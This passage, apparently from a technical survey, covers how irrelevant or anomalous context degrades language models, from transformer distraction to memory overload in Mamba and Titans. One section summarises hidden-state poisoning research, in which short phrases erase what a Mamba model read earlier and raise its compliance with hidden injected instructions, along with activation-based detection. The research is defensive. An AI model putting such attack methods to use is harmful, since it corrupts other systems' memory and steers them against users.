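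Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of being able to do this without examples, and it had a strong bias towards answering "dropout". It correctly identified noise at most 15.5% of the time, though this rose to 89.6% when the choices were "masking" and "jitter".

This differs from noticing noise in the input. The sentences contained no errors, and the researchers altered the models' computation directly, which a user typing nonsense cannot do. The researchers also told the models, in the question, that something had been disturbed. The experiment does not show how often the models would wrongly report a disturbance in an ordinary conversation, which is what an operator would most need to know.

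### What happens after a flag

Rare anomalies make even a good detector wrong most of the time. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are anomalous, and its detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 1,000 | 950 |
| Normal | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags (1.9%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 1,000 normal inputs. A conformal threshold can be that strict if the operator has at least 1,000 normal reference inputs, but the detector will then usually catch fewer anomalies.

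The right response to a flag depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If the service refuses every flagged input, it turns away 49,950 legitimate requests to stop 950 anomalies. That may be acceptable for an agent that moves money, but it is hard to justify for one that recommends films. Refusal protects later answers only if the software also removes the flagged text from the context.

The service can use a gentler fallback, such as asking the user to rephrase, sending the request to a more suitable agent, or answering without access to sensitive tools. SCOPE and Shaheen and Mendelson's method both allow rerouting as well as rejection. With a fallback, a false alarm causes a short delay or a slightly worse answer, so the operator can tolerate many more of them.

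Human review is the most time-consuming option. At two minutes each, 50,900 flags would take nearly 1,700 hours. A second automatic detector could shorten the queue. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 3,400 inputs would remain, just over a quarter of them anomalous. Two detectors that both react to input length would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would remove fewer false alarms.

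Reviewers also face the problem that Waymo's remote staff had during the blackout, when many unusual situations came at once. If anomalies rose from 1,000 to 100,000 per million inputs, flags would be more reliable, with about 68% correct, but reviewers would have 140,000 to read and less time for each.

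## From 2023: unusual text that stays in the context

A message that a detector has flagged stays in the model's context for every later answer unless the software deletes it, and a conversation with an agent can last for hours.

### How old text keeps its influence

Most current language models are transformers, networks whose attention heads pass information between tokens as weighted averages. To set the weights, a head computes two lists of d numbers for each token, called the query and the key, alongside the list that it averages, called the value. Token i compares its query with the key of every token up to its own position and gives token j the weight

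$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_{m\le i}e^{q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Serving software caches the activations called keys and values, so the model can use old text in this processed form for as long as the cache keeps it.

Because the weights add up to 1, irrelevant tokens can take weight from relevant ones. Suppose ten relevant tokens each have an exponent of 2 and the irrelevant ones have an exponent of 0. The relevant tokens together get 42% of the weight if there are 100 irrelevant tokens, but only 7% if there are 1,000. If the head instead gives the relevant tokens an exponent of 8, they get 97% even with 1,000 irrelevant tokens. Old text therefore has little effect on a head that distinguishes it sharply enough from what the model needs.

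### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 easy arithmetic problems and added a sentence to each that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence mentions a neighbor who buys shampoo every ten months. With one style of prompt, the model mixed up the two and answered that Maria spends $960 a year on soap, when the correct answer is $48.

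Codex, an OpenAI model, solved 95.0% of the original problems when it reasoned step by step, but only 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the problems. Telling it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the 72.4% score to 77.8%, and taking a majority vote over 20 answers raised it to 88.1%. The score on the original problems is slightly inflated because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompts had already solved.

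Sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more (to 63.1%) than unrelated ones did (to 80.7%). *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that irrelevant facts affected both the models' choice of steps and their arithmetic, and that training with strong distractors helped.

Extra text can also improve a model's answer. According to *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B tended to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" or "football". When the prompt was preceded by a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model favored "Spanish".

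### Conversations that take a wrong turn

A model's own replies also stay in the context. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one message at a time. In one example, the user asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

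Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. The models' best attempts were only somewhat worse, but their results became much less consistent, with good and bad runs on the same instruction differing by about 50 points. Models often answered too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers. This happened even when the instruction was split across only two messages.

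Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's information, on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per message | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per message, then all pieces again | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

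Comparing the second and fourth rows is close to testing an exposed model against an unexposed copy. In both rows, the last message contains all the information needed to answer, but in the fourth an earlier conversation is still in the context. With that conversation present, GPT-4o mini scored 18 points lower and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower. The true effect may be larger, because the earlier turns also gave the models extra chances to answer correctly.

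Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They blame a mismatch between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of capability. This could explain the first wrong answer, but it is a weaker explanation for the gap that remains in these rows after the user has restated the whole task.

Newer models still show the effect. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on 750 multi-step factual questions. Answer quality was 17% lower in conversation when the models worked from memory. When they could search documents, quality was 11.7% lower if each search used all the user's messages so far and 16.3% lower if each search used only the latest message. These losses are smaller than 39%, but the tasks were different,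 so the comparison doesn't show that models have improved.

Training can remove most of the gap, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) taught models with 3 to 14 billion weights to respond to a gradually revealed instruction as they would if they had all of it. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

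Long tasks fail more often than short ones even if old mistakes have no influence. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing t steps without an error is p^t. At 99% per step, that chance falls below half after 69 steps. To show that past errors do harm, researchers have to show that p itself falls.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a very simple task to test how errors in a model's earlier answers affect its later accuracy. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, and at every turn it had to add the number for a given word to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that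 total was wrong.

With an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Three very large models, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect under the same condition, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The histories had the same number of turns and the same format, so the errors must have caused the drop.

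The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this could explain the result, or that reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to continue a pattern.

Reasoning did not help in Laban and Hayashi's conversations. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 kept 64% and 61% of their single-message performance, much like the other models. This is probably because Jay's problem requires information from several messages, while the running total can be updated from the last answer and the new word. A reasoning model can work out each addition afresh, but in Jay's problem it still has to separate what the user said from what it assumed. The reasoning models' replies were also a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

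Similar loops may occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failed agent runs and estimated that earlier errors had contributed to later ones in about 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third. These estimates rely on judgment, so they are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

### The intrusion pathway

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, examined the internals of five open models to find how irrelevant text impairs their predictions. In their main example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, which cuts its odds against a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of three. A longer sentence about computers lowers the logit by 2.3, while "The capital of France is Paris" raises it by 1.8.

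They describe the route as follows:

1. The model adds associated information to the activations for "Germany" as usual, so it has not lost what it knows about the country. It does the same for "Computers".
2. Some attention heads copy content from "Computers" to the last token, where the model predicts the next word.
3. Middle-layer heads that look for an answer of the right kind mostly ignore the sentence. They give unrelated text about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer in a helpful sentence.
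4. A small set of other heads, mostly in late layers, attend to the sentence and contribute less to the correct answer.

Kukreja and colleagues call the last group intrusion heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads are in the last third of the layers. The researchers split each head's output into P, which comes from the irrelevant text, and U, which comes from everything else. P promotes words related to computers but barely suppresses "Berlin". Most of the drop in support for "Berlin" comes from U, because the heads draw less useful information from the question itself.

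The proposed repair stops these heads from reading the irrelevant text. If that text had a share a of a head's attention, the remaining weights grow until they add up to 1 again:

$$o=P+U\quad\longrightarrow\quad o_{\text{masked}}=\frac{U}{1-a}$$

With a = 20%, the mask removes P and makes U 25% larger. Applying it to about ten heads, 1% of the total, recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. For one task, a set of medical questions, the main results report a 63% recovery, but an appendix reports 45% on matched conditions. Using the appendix figure would lower the average to 52%. An operator has to specify which text to block, since the mask has no way to determine relevance.

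A second intervention recovered 97.6% by replacing the last token's activations with those from a run without the distracting text. In Llama, this replacement happened with only two of the 32 layers left to run, so it nearly copied in the clean run's answer. The high figure is therefore little evidence of where the harm began.

The ten-head mask barely helped on simple factual recall. Irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama by 1.45 for short passages and 1.88 for long ones, and the mask restored only 0.009 and 0.015, less than 1% of the loss. The mask may therefore help on the larger tasks for a reason that the recall experiments did not uncover. Irrelevant text is also not always harmful, as short irrelevant passages raised the correct answer's logit in Qwen2.5-7B by 0.5 on average.

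### Does the harm level off?

Kukreja and colleagues varied the length of the irrelevant text from one token to 300. The loss of support for the correct answer stopped growing at about 50 tokens. On HotpotQA, where a model must combine facts from two passages, their own results look very different:

| Model | No added passages | 2 added | 4 added | 6 added | 8 added | 8 added, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
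| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 70% | 44% | 22% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 62% | 40% | 30% | 24% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 74% | 50% | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 42% | 42% | 32% | 22% | 18% | 38% |

Accuracy on HotpotQA was still falling at eight Wikipedia passages, which run to far more than 50 tokens. This can be consistent with the plateau at 50 tokens in the recall test because the two tests measure different things. In the recall test, the model can already answer without the extra text, which only disturbs it. In HotpotQA, it must find two useful passages among a growing number of plausible ones, and each new passage is another chance to pick the wrong facts. On the medical questions, most of the loss had occurred by the second irrelevant abstract, and doubling the number to four changed little. The plateau at 50 tokens therefore doesn't justify assuming that a long context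 is safe.

The HotpotQA test cannot separate the effects of length and content, because every added passage increases both. Replacing the passages with equally long neutral filler would help. The running totals and the arithmetic problems provide clearer evidence. In the running totals, length alone hurt smaller models, and errors hurt even the largest non-reasoning models. In the arithmetic problems, the topic of a single sentence changed accuracy by almost 18 points.

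### Ways to clean a context

| Remedy | What it removes | What it may preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a fresh context | All earlier text and its cache | Whatever the user copies over, including mistakes |
| Restating the task | Nothing | The whole conversation, now with a clear request at the end |
| Removing failed attempts | The model's wrong answers | The user's messages, and wrong assumptions in any replies that remain |
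| Summarising | Wording and many details | The summariser's understanding of the conversation, right or wrong |
| Evicting old tokens | The oldest text, useful or not | Recent text, including recent errors |

In Laban and Hayashi's results, a fresh context containing the complete task worked best, scoring within about two points of the original instruction. Restating the task in the old conversation recovered only around half of the loss. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into a new chat.

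That advice carries a risk. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested a second model that extracts the task from a conversation before the first model answers. When the second model could see the first one's replies, accuracy on two of three tasks was lower than when the conversation was left unchanged. Telling the second model to ignore the replies did not solve the problem, but hiding them did. A user who wants a clean start is probably better off copying their own messages than asking the confused model for a summary.

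The resulting method, AC3, rebuilds the context from the user's messages and a checked account of earlier work. It raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4% on coding conversations chosen for their difficulty. An ordinary summary of the history did not raise accuracy as much, even with more computation.

Deleting all the model's replies also works well if the user's messages contain the whole task, but it fails badly when the replies contain something the model needs. In simulated telecom support, where agents use software tools, deletion lowered success to 0% for every model because it also removed the tools' results. AC3 avoided this drop to zero but still scored 7 to 12 points below the untouched conversation. When the researchers planted correct facts in the model's replies, a reset removed most of them.

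Many agents automatically summarise old text when the context fills up, a step called compaction. *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how personal agents use earlier evidence, found that long contexts before compaction and shortened ones after it caused different kinds of failure. Compaction can therefore fix problems caused by length but lose evidence the agent needs. GPT-5 stayed correct across all the stages in 76 of 100 cases, while open models were less stable.

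Evicting old text suits tasks that depend only on recent text. When Sinha and colleagues limited Gemma 3 12B's context to its latest turns, it stayed accurate for longer, and smaller windows worked better. Its task was to keep a running total, which requires nothing older than the last answer, but an agent could lose its original instructions this way. Evicting the first tokens would also remove the attention sink.

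If the software deletes a token from the cache but keeps the later ones, their keys and values may still carry traces of the deleted token, because the model computed them while it could attend to that token. Rebuilding the cache from the remaining text removes those traces, but it does not correct any wrong statement in that text that the model wrote under the deleted text's influence.

### Does clearing the context restore the model?

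If a model's weights are fixed and it has no other stored state, clearing the context fully restores it, just as earlier images cannot affect a fixed classifier. Any damage that seems to last must come from something stored outside the model, such as a file an agent changed or a summary the product saved for later sessions.

An operator can check a real product by giving a cleared copy and a fresh one the same prompt many times and comparing the two groups of answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) provide a suitable test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, though they designed it for comparing prompts and model versions. The test measures how similar in meaning the answers are within one group and between the two groups, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance gives a difference at least as large. If 9 of 999 shuffles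 do, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 1%, which suggests that something remained after the clearing. A high p-value does not prove that the copies are identical, because the difference may be too small for the sample to detect or may appear only with other prompts.

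## From 2024: recurrent models with a fixed-size memory

Clearing a transformer's context works because the old text is stored as a list of tokens that software can cut. A recurrent language model instead merges each token into a fixed-size set of numbers, the recurrent state, and then no longer needs the token. This saves a lot of memory. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026), which compared language models with about 3 billion weights, measured memory use at 256,000 tokens as 82 gigabytes for the version with attention and 7.5 gigabytes for the recurrent one. But software can't simply delete one bad message from the state, because the message is mixed in with everything else the model has processed.

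### One state for everything read so far

Most research on this problem concerns Mamba, a recurrent design that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, and its successor Mamba-2, from 2024. Each layer contains many heads that work in parallel. After every token, each head updates its own state h:

$$h_t=\alpha_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t$$

Here x_t is the content to store, and B_t works like an address that determines which parts of the state receive it. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old state that the head keeps. To read from the state, the head computes another address, C_t, and multiplies it by h_t.

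Applying the update repeatedly shows what the state contains:

$$h_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)B_i x_i$$

The memory is a single sum over all the tokens so far, each scaled down by every α that came after it. If the head reads the memory using an earlier token's address, it retrieves that token's content plus some of the content of every token with an overlapping address.

Addresses that do not overlap would prevent this interference, but a standard Mamba-2 address has 128 numbers, which allows only 128 such addresses. Suppose the addresses are random, all contents are equally large and the head forgets nothing. After about 128 tokens, the interference is typically as large as the content the head is retrieving, and after 8,192 tokens it is eight times as large. If α is instead 0.99, the interference levels off at about 62% of the size of the newest token's content,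 but the content from 100 tokens ago has shrunk to 37% of its original size. Training can produce better addresses than random ones, but there is still a trade-off between interference and forgetting.

In Mamba-2, a single number called the gate, Δ_t, controls both parts of the update:

$$\alpha_t=e^{-\Delta_t e^{A}},\qquad B_t\ \text{is proportional to}\ \Delta_t$$

The head learns the constant A during training. If e^A is 1, a gate of 0.001 keeps 99.9% of the old state and writes the new token weakly, while a gate of 0.69 keeps 50% and writes the token 690 times more strongly. A head therefore cannot write a token strongly without erasing much of its old state.

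### Too little forgetting and too much

A recurrent model can fail in two opposite ways. In overload, it forgets too little, and old tokens interfere with new ones. In overwriting, it forgets too much, and a few tokens erase what came before. The table shows how quickly old content fades if α stays constant:

| Share kept per token | Half-life | Left after 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 token | Practically nothing |
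| 0.99 | 69 tokens | Practically nothing |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 tokens | 44% |
| 0.99999963 | 1.9 million tokens | 99.7% |

In the first row, six tokens reduce the old state to 1.6% of its size. The last row comes from measurements of a real model, described below.

The same arithmetic shows how long the effects of noise can last. Suppose copy A of a model has read noise and copy B has read normal text, and both then read the same clean text. In the first layer, α, B and x depend only on the last few tokens, so they soon become identical in the two copies. From then on, the difference between the two states shrinks by the same factor as everything else in memory:

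$$h^{A}_t-h^{B}_t=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)\big(h^{A}_0-h^{B}_0\big)$$

A head that halves its state at every token loses almost all trace of the noise after ten tokens, while a head that keeps 99.7% of its memory over 8,192 tokens also keeps 99.7% of the difference between the two copies. The rule is only approximate in deeper layers, because the two copies' inputs to those layers also differ. Only a test can show whether the remaining difference makes the model's answers worse.

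### Overload in Mamba-2

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, studied memory and forgetting in official Mamba-2 models. Of the eight heads they plotted from one layer, three still held more than 99.7% of the first token's contribution after about 8,000 tokens.

They then hid a five-digit number in a long filler text and asked the models to repeat it. All but the smallest model were nearly perfect up to 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 their accuracy was poor or zero, even when the number appeared near the end. If the models had only forgotten old text, they would still have found recent numbers, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the models had kept too much of the old text.

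To check this, they forced the models to forget, without any retraining. One method multiplied every α by 0.9999 and every B by 0.75. The first change alone would cut the first token's share after 8,192 tokens from 99.7% to 44%. Another method exploits the fact that the state is a sum. It subtracts what remains of the state from r tokens ago, which leaves only the contribution of the last r tokens:

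$$h^{(r)}_t=h_t-\Big(\prod_{j=t-r+1}^{t}\alpha_j\Big)h_{t-r}$$

Both methods reduced the models' prediction errors on long texts, though the first made predictions on short texts somewhat worse. The subtraction nearly deletes old messages from a recurrent state, but some traces remain because deeper layers receive inputs that earlier layers computed while the old text was still within those earlier layers' last r tokens.

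Another experiment used only newline characters as input. Once the stream was longer than the training texts, the mean and variance of some heads' states changed sharply. At 20,000 tokens, a few channels accounted for most of the excess variance in one such head, while the rest stayed fairly stable. With constant inputs and a half-life of 1.9 million tokens, a state would still be growing almost in proportion to the length of the stream. That explains steady growth but not a sudden change, so something else must also have shifted. Chen and colleagues chose newlines because they are easy to reproduce, and the models' predictions also deteriorated on ordinary long texts, so the experiment does not show that newlines are especially harmful.

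The researchers blame training texts that are too short for the size of the state. If the state can hold a whole training text, the model can do well in training without learning to forget. When they trained a model from scratch on texts of 512 tokens, early versions could find hidden numbers in longer texts. With more training, the model improved on texts of up to 512 tokens but got worse on longer ones.

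Training on longer texts solved the problem. The minimum length needed grew linearly with the size of the state, by about 5,200 tokens for every million numbers in it. After further training on long texts, a model with 370 million weights almost always found the number hidden in 256,000 tokens of text. But the filler in that test is repetitive and gives the model little to store, so a real document of the same length would be much harder.

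### States that training never produced

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, offer a broader explanation, which they call the unexplored states hypothesis. During ordinary training, every text starts with an empty state, so the model is trained only on states that short texts can produce. A long stream leads to states that did not occur in training.

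They tested it by briefly training official Mamba-2 models with different starting states. After 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, they checked how well each model predicted texts of up to 32,000 tokens:

| Starting state during the extra training | 370 million weights | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still failed | Still failed |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real states | Much better | Much better | Still failed |
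| Final state from a different text | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Final state from the previous part of the same text | Worked | Worked | Worked |

Random noise did little because it doesn't resemble the states that text produces, especially in larger models. The third method works even though the model never trains on a long text. After 500 training steps with this method, models trained on 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000 tokens.

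The extra training also showed that a large state does not by itself make a model fail. In the original model with 130 million weights, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. After the extra training, the spread hardly changed over that range, but it was larger than before at almost every position. An alarm triggered by a large state could therefore flag a healthy model, so a change from the model's usual range would be a better warning sign.

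Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also measured how much a model's prediction depends on text from long ago. They compare the probabilities q that it gives for the next token after reading a whole text with those it gives after reading only the part from position t onwards:

$$\mathrm{EffRem}_T(t)=\tfrac12\sum_{v}\big|\,q(v\mid x_{0:T})-q(v\mid x_{t:T})\,\big|$$

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model gives "Paris" 90% and "Rome" 10% after reading the whole text, but 60% and 40% after reading only the recent part, the result is 0.3. This measure is close to comparing an exposed model with an unexposed copy, since both have read the same recent text and only one has read what came before. On texts four times as long as its training texts, the 1.3-billion-weight Mamba-2 depended heavily on the very first tokens. The extra training greatly reduced this dependence.

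A high score shows influence but not necessarily harm, because some tasks require a model to remember an early fact. But the models' predictions got worse at the same lengths, which suggests that much of the influence was harmful.

The two explanations are fairly compatible. A model trained on realistic starting states learns to keep working when its memory is already full, and it may do so partly by forgetting more, as the lower dependence on early tokens suggests. However, the papers give different training lengths for the official Mamba-2 models. Chen and colleagues say 8,000 tokens, while Buitrago Ruiz and Gu say 2,048. Gu helped create Mamba, so the lower figure is probably right. In that case, the models could still find hidden numbers at about four times their training length, and the failure began further past that length than *Stuffed Mamba* suggests.

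### Gates that respond too late

Mamba-2 can fail even when it needs to store very little. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Each model received a name, then an invented phone book, and had to give that person's number. Because the name came first, a model could in principle ignore every other entry, but accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book got longer.

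Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books. Yarden and colleagues traced the difference to the gates. They ran the model on phone books with and without the word, then copied the gate values for the ten digits of the right number from the marked version into the unmarked one. This raised accuracy almost to the marked level, and copying the values the other way lowered it to the unmarked level. Multiplying the same gate values by a large enough constant made the model nearly perfect, though this required knowing in advance where the answer was.

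The gates were wrong because each layer computes them from the current token's activations alone, and information about the token's relevance builds up slowly in those activations through the layers. With the marker, a simple classifier could detect relevance after one or two layers. Without it, detection took nearly ten layers to reach its full level, and the gates lagged several layers behind that. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already made their updates.

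The same delay could affect how these models handle noise. If the information that marks a passage as irrelevant is not yet available in early layers, those layers cannot selectively keep the passage out of their states. This is an inference, because Yarden and colleagues tested only orderly phone books. Their results do show that a larger state would not solve the problem by itself.

### A recurrent model that outlasted attention

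Recurrent models do not always handle excess length worse than transformers. *Fixed State, Long Reach* trained three models on texts of 1,024 tokens, using the same data. One used attention, one used Mamba-2 layers and the third mixed the two. The table shows how accurately they found a hidden number in longer texts:

| Length of text | Attention | Mixed | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 100% | 100% | 99% |
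| 2 times as long | 12% | 53% | 76% |
| 4 times | 2% | 38% | 32% |
| 8 times | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 16 times | 0% | 2% | 22% |

Attention failed because it relies on position numbers and had never been trained on any above 1,024. Mamba's state has no position numbers. A standard adjustment to these numbers did not help the pure attention model, but it raised the mixed model's score at 16 times the training length from 2% to 14%.

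Mamba's 22% at the longest length overstates how well it remembered older text. The researchers hid the number at five depths, and Mamba's accuracy was 99% at the most recent one. If the average gives each depth equal weight, accuracy at the other four was only about 3%. The model had mostly forgotten the old text but could still use the new. A recurrent model should behave this way when its memory is full, but the overloaded models in *Stuffed Mamba* lost the recent text too.

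It is not clear why this model learned to forget. Its state has about a quarter as many numbers per layer as a standard Mamba-2 of the same width, which should make forgetting easier to learn. But according to Chen and colleagues' straight line, it would still need training texts of roughly 19,000 tokens, about 19 times as long as the ones it had. The models also write 32 tokens at a time by filling in blanks, a method called block diffusion, so the result may not carry over to most language models, which write one token at a time.

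On a set of more realistic long tasks, Mamba scored 11.2% at 2,000 tokens and 10.2% at 16,000, while the attention model's score fell from 7.1% to 3.6%. All these scores are low. A transformer trained on long texts would not have the same trouble with positions, so the comparison mainly applies to models given texts much longer than those they were trained on.

### Hidden-state poisoning

An attacker can also cause overwriting deliberately. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short phrases that make a model lose information it read earlier. In theory, an attacker needs only a few tokens with a low α and a large contribution of their own. Each token then shrinks the old state, and the attacker's text dominates what remains.

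To test this, they gave models the abstract of a scientific paper, then a harmful phrase, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. The score is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. For two-way questions it is

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{accuracy}-0.5}{0.5}\right)$$

A Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights scored 0.242 without a harmful phrase. Adding one lowered the score by 62% on average across seven phrases, which corresponds to a fall in accuracy from about 62% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. When Le Mercier and colleagues combined several versions of the prompt, five of the phrases lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points, and the other two had no statistically clear effect.

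The harm was still present after the six unrelated abstracts, which contain about 1,600 tokens of normal text. This matches part of the definition of state corruption, because the phrase was the only difference between the two runs. However, the questions covered only what the model had read before the phrase, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would also have handled new information worse.

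The model was probably not just following an instruction to forget. In a larger set of phrases, the score fell 5.4 points after a phrase stating that the model's information had been safely kept, compared with 7.5 points after a matching phrase stating that it had been deleted. But some of the information may have survived. When the researchers added a reminder before the questions to focus on the first abstract, the average score under attack was 0.165, compared with 0.091 without it. A reminder cannot restore erased information, so part of the loss may have come from the model failing to use information it still had.

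The comparison with transformers is not entirely clean. SmolLM3-3B, a transformer of similar size, stayed near 1.0 under every phrase, but unlike the Mamba model, it was trained to follow instructions. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer that matches the Mamba model in size and training data, scored only 0.033 without an attack, so its score could barely fall. Le Mercier and colleagues know of no openly available Mamba model of that size trained to follow instructions, so they base their claim mainly on the mechanism.

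Models that combine Mamba layers with attention may be safer, because attention can still access the original text. Jamba-1.7-Mini, a model with 52 billion weights whose Mamba layers outnumber its attention layers seven to one, scored at least 0.99 with all seven phrases. Its score fell to zero under a trigger the researchers found by automated search, but so did the score of Pythia, which has no recurrent state. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the trigger probably combined several kinds of failure, so the result is weak evidence about recurrent memory in particular.

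The researchers regard a separate test as better evidence. They hid instructions in text that the model was supposed to process and counted how often it followed them. Adding attack phrases before the instructions raised that rate from 49% to 74% for Jamba and from 40% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, but lowered it from 27% to 17% for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. These results fit the idea that recurrent layers add a weakness, but the three models also differ in size and training, which could explain some of the gap.

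The seven simple phrases harmed Mamba-2 less than they harmed the original Mamba, and some even raised its score. A targeted search then found other phrases that lowered its score to the level of random guessing.

The attacks leave signs that a monitor could detect. The size of the activations in the middle layers just after a phrase closely tracked the damage, with a correlation of −0.97 between size and score in one layer, though that figure comes from only a handful of phrases. The same team has since built CLASP, a detector that uses these activations to find poisoned text in job applications. Its F1 score was 99.3%, and 91.6% on attacks with an unfamiliar structure.

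An operator can undo this kind of damage by resetting the state to zero, but that also erases everything useful from the conversation. The operator can instead save a copy of the state before the model reads an untrusted document, which takes little memory because the state has a fixed size. If the document turns out to be harmful, restoring the copy loses only what came after the save. In a mixed model, the software would also have to restore the attention cache.

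### Titans: storing what is surprising

Later designs replace the simple sum with a memory that learns as it reads. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use a small neural network, M, whose weights change with every token. The rest of the model's learned weights stay fixed. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, and the memory should return v when it receives k. Its error is

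$$\ell(M;x_t)=\|M(k_t)-v_t\|^2$$

The gradient of this error, g_t, shows how the memory's weights would have to change to reduce it. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, because it is large when the memory predicts the value badly. The update has two steps:

$$S_t=-\theta_t\,g_t+\eta_t\,S_{t-1}$$

$$M_t=(1-f_t)M_{t-1}+S_t$$

θ_t sets how strongly the current surprise counts, η_t sets how much earlier surprise carries over, and f_t sets what share of the memory the model forgets. The model computes all three from its input. The carry-over exists because important details often follow a surprising event without being surprising themselves.

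This design works well on texts with long stretches of filler. After training on texts of 4,000 tokens, Titans' memory, even without attention, found hidden items in texts of 16,000 tokens with 80% to 96% accuracy across three tests. Mamba-2's accuracy was between 0% and 5%. In a separate comparison, removing the memory's ability to forget lowered accuracy on long texts from 92.7% to 85.6%.

Repetitive filler, such as a stream of newlines, soon becomes predictable, so the memory should store little more of it. Random characters stay unpredictable, so each one may produce a large error and, under the equations, influence the memory more than an ordinary word does. If η stays at 0.9, a single surprising token still affects the memory with 35% of its original force ten tokens later.

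A trained model might avoid this by lowering θ and η when the input looks like nonsense. Behrouz and colleagues' main experiments cover language, finding hidden items, time series and DNA, but none tests what the memory stores after it receives noise. The claim that Titans stores noise is therefore a prediction from its equations, not an experimental finding.

If it does happen, it may be less dangerous than the damage to image classifiers that adapt with Tent, whose wrong labels can reinforce themselves. Titans stores values that come from the input, so its memory may fill up with useless associations without reinforcing its own mistakes in the same way.

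### MIRAS: limiting the effect of a large error

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Connected*, address the sensitivity to extreme inputs directly. They present MIRAS, a framework for designing such memories, and one of its models, YAAD, replaces squared error with a form of Huber's loss, which limits how hard an outlier can pull. For a simple memory that consists of a matrix W, let e = Wk − v be its error on the current token. One version of the update is

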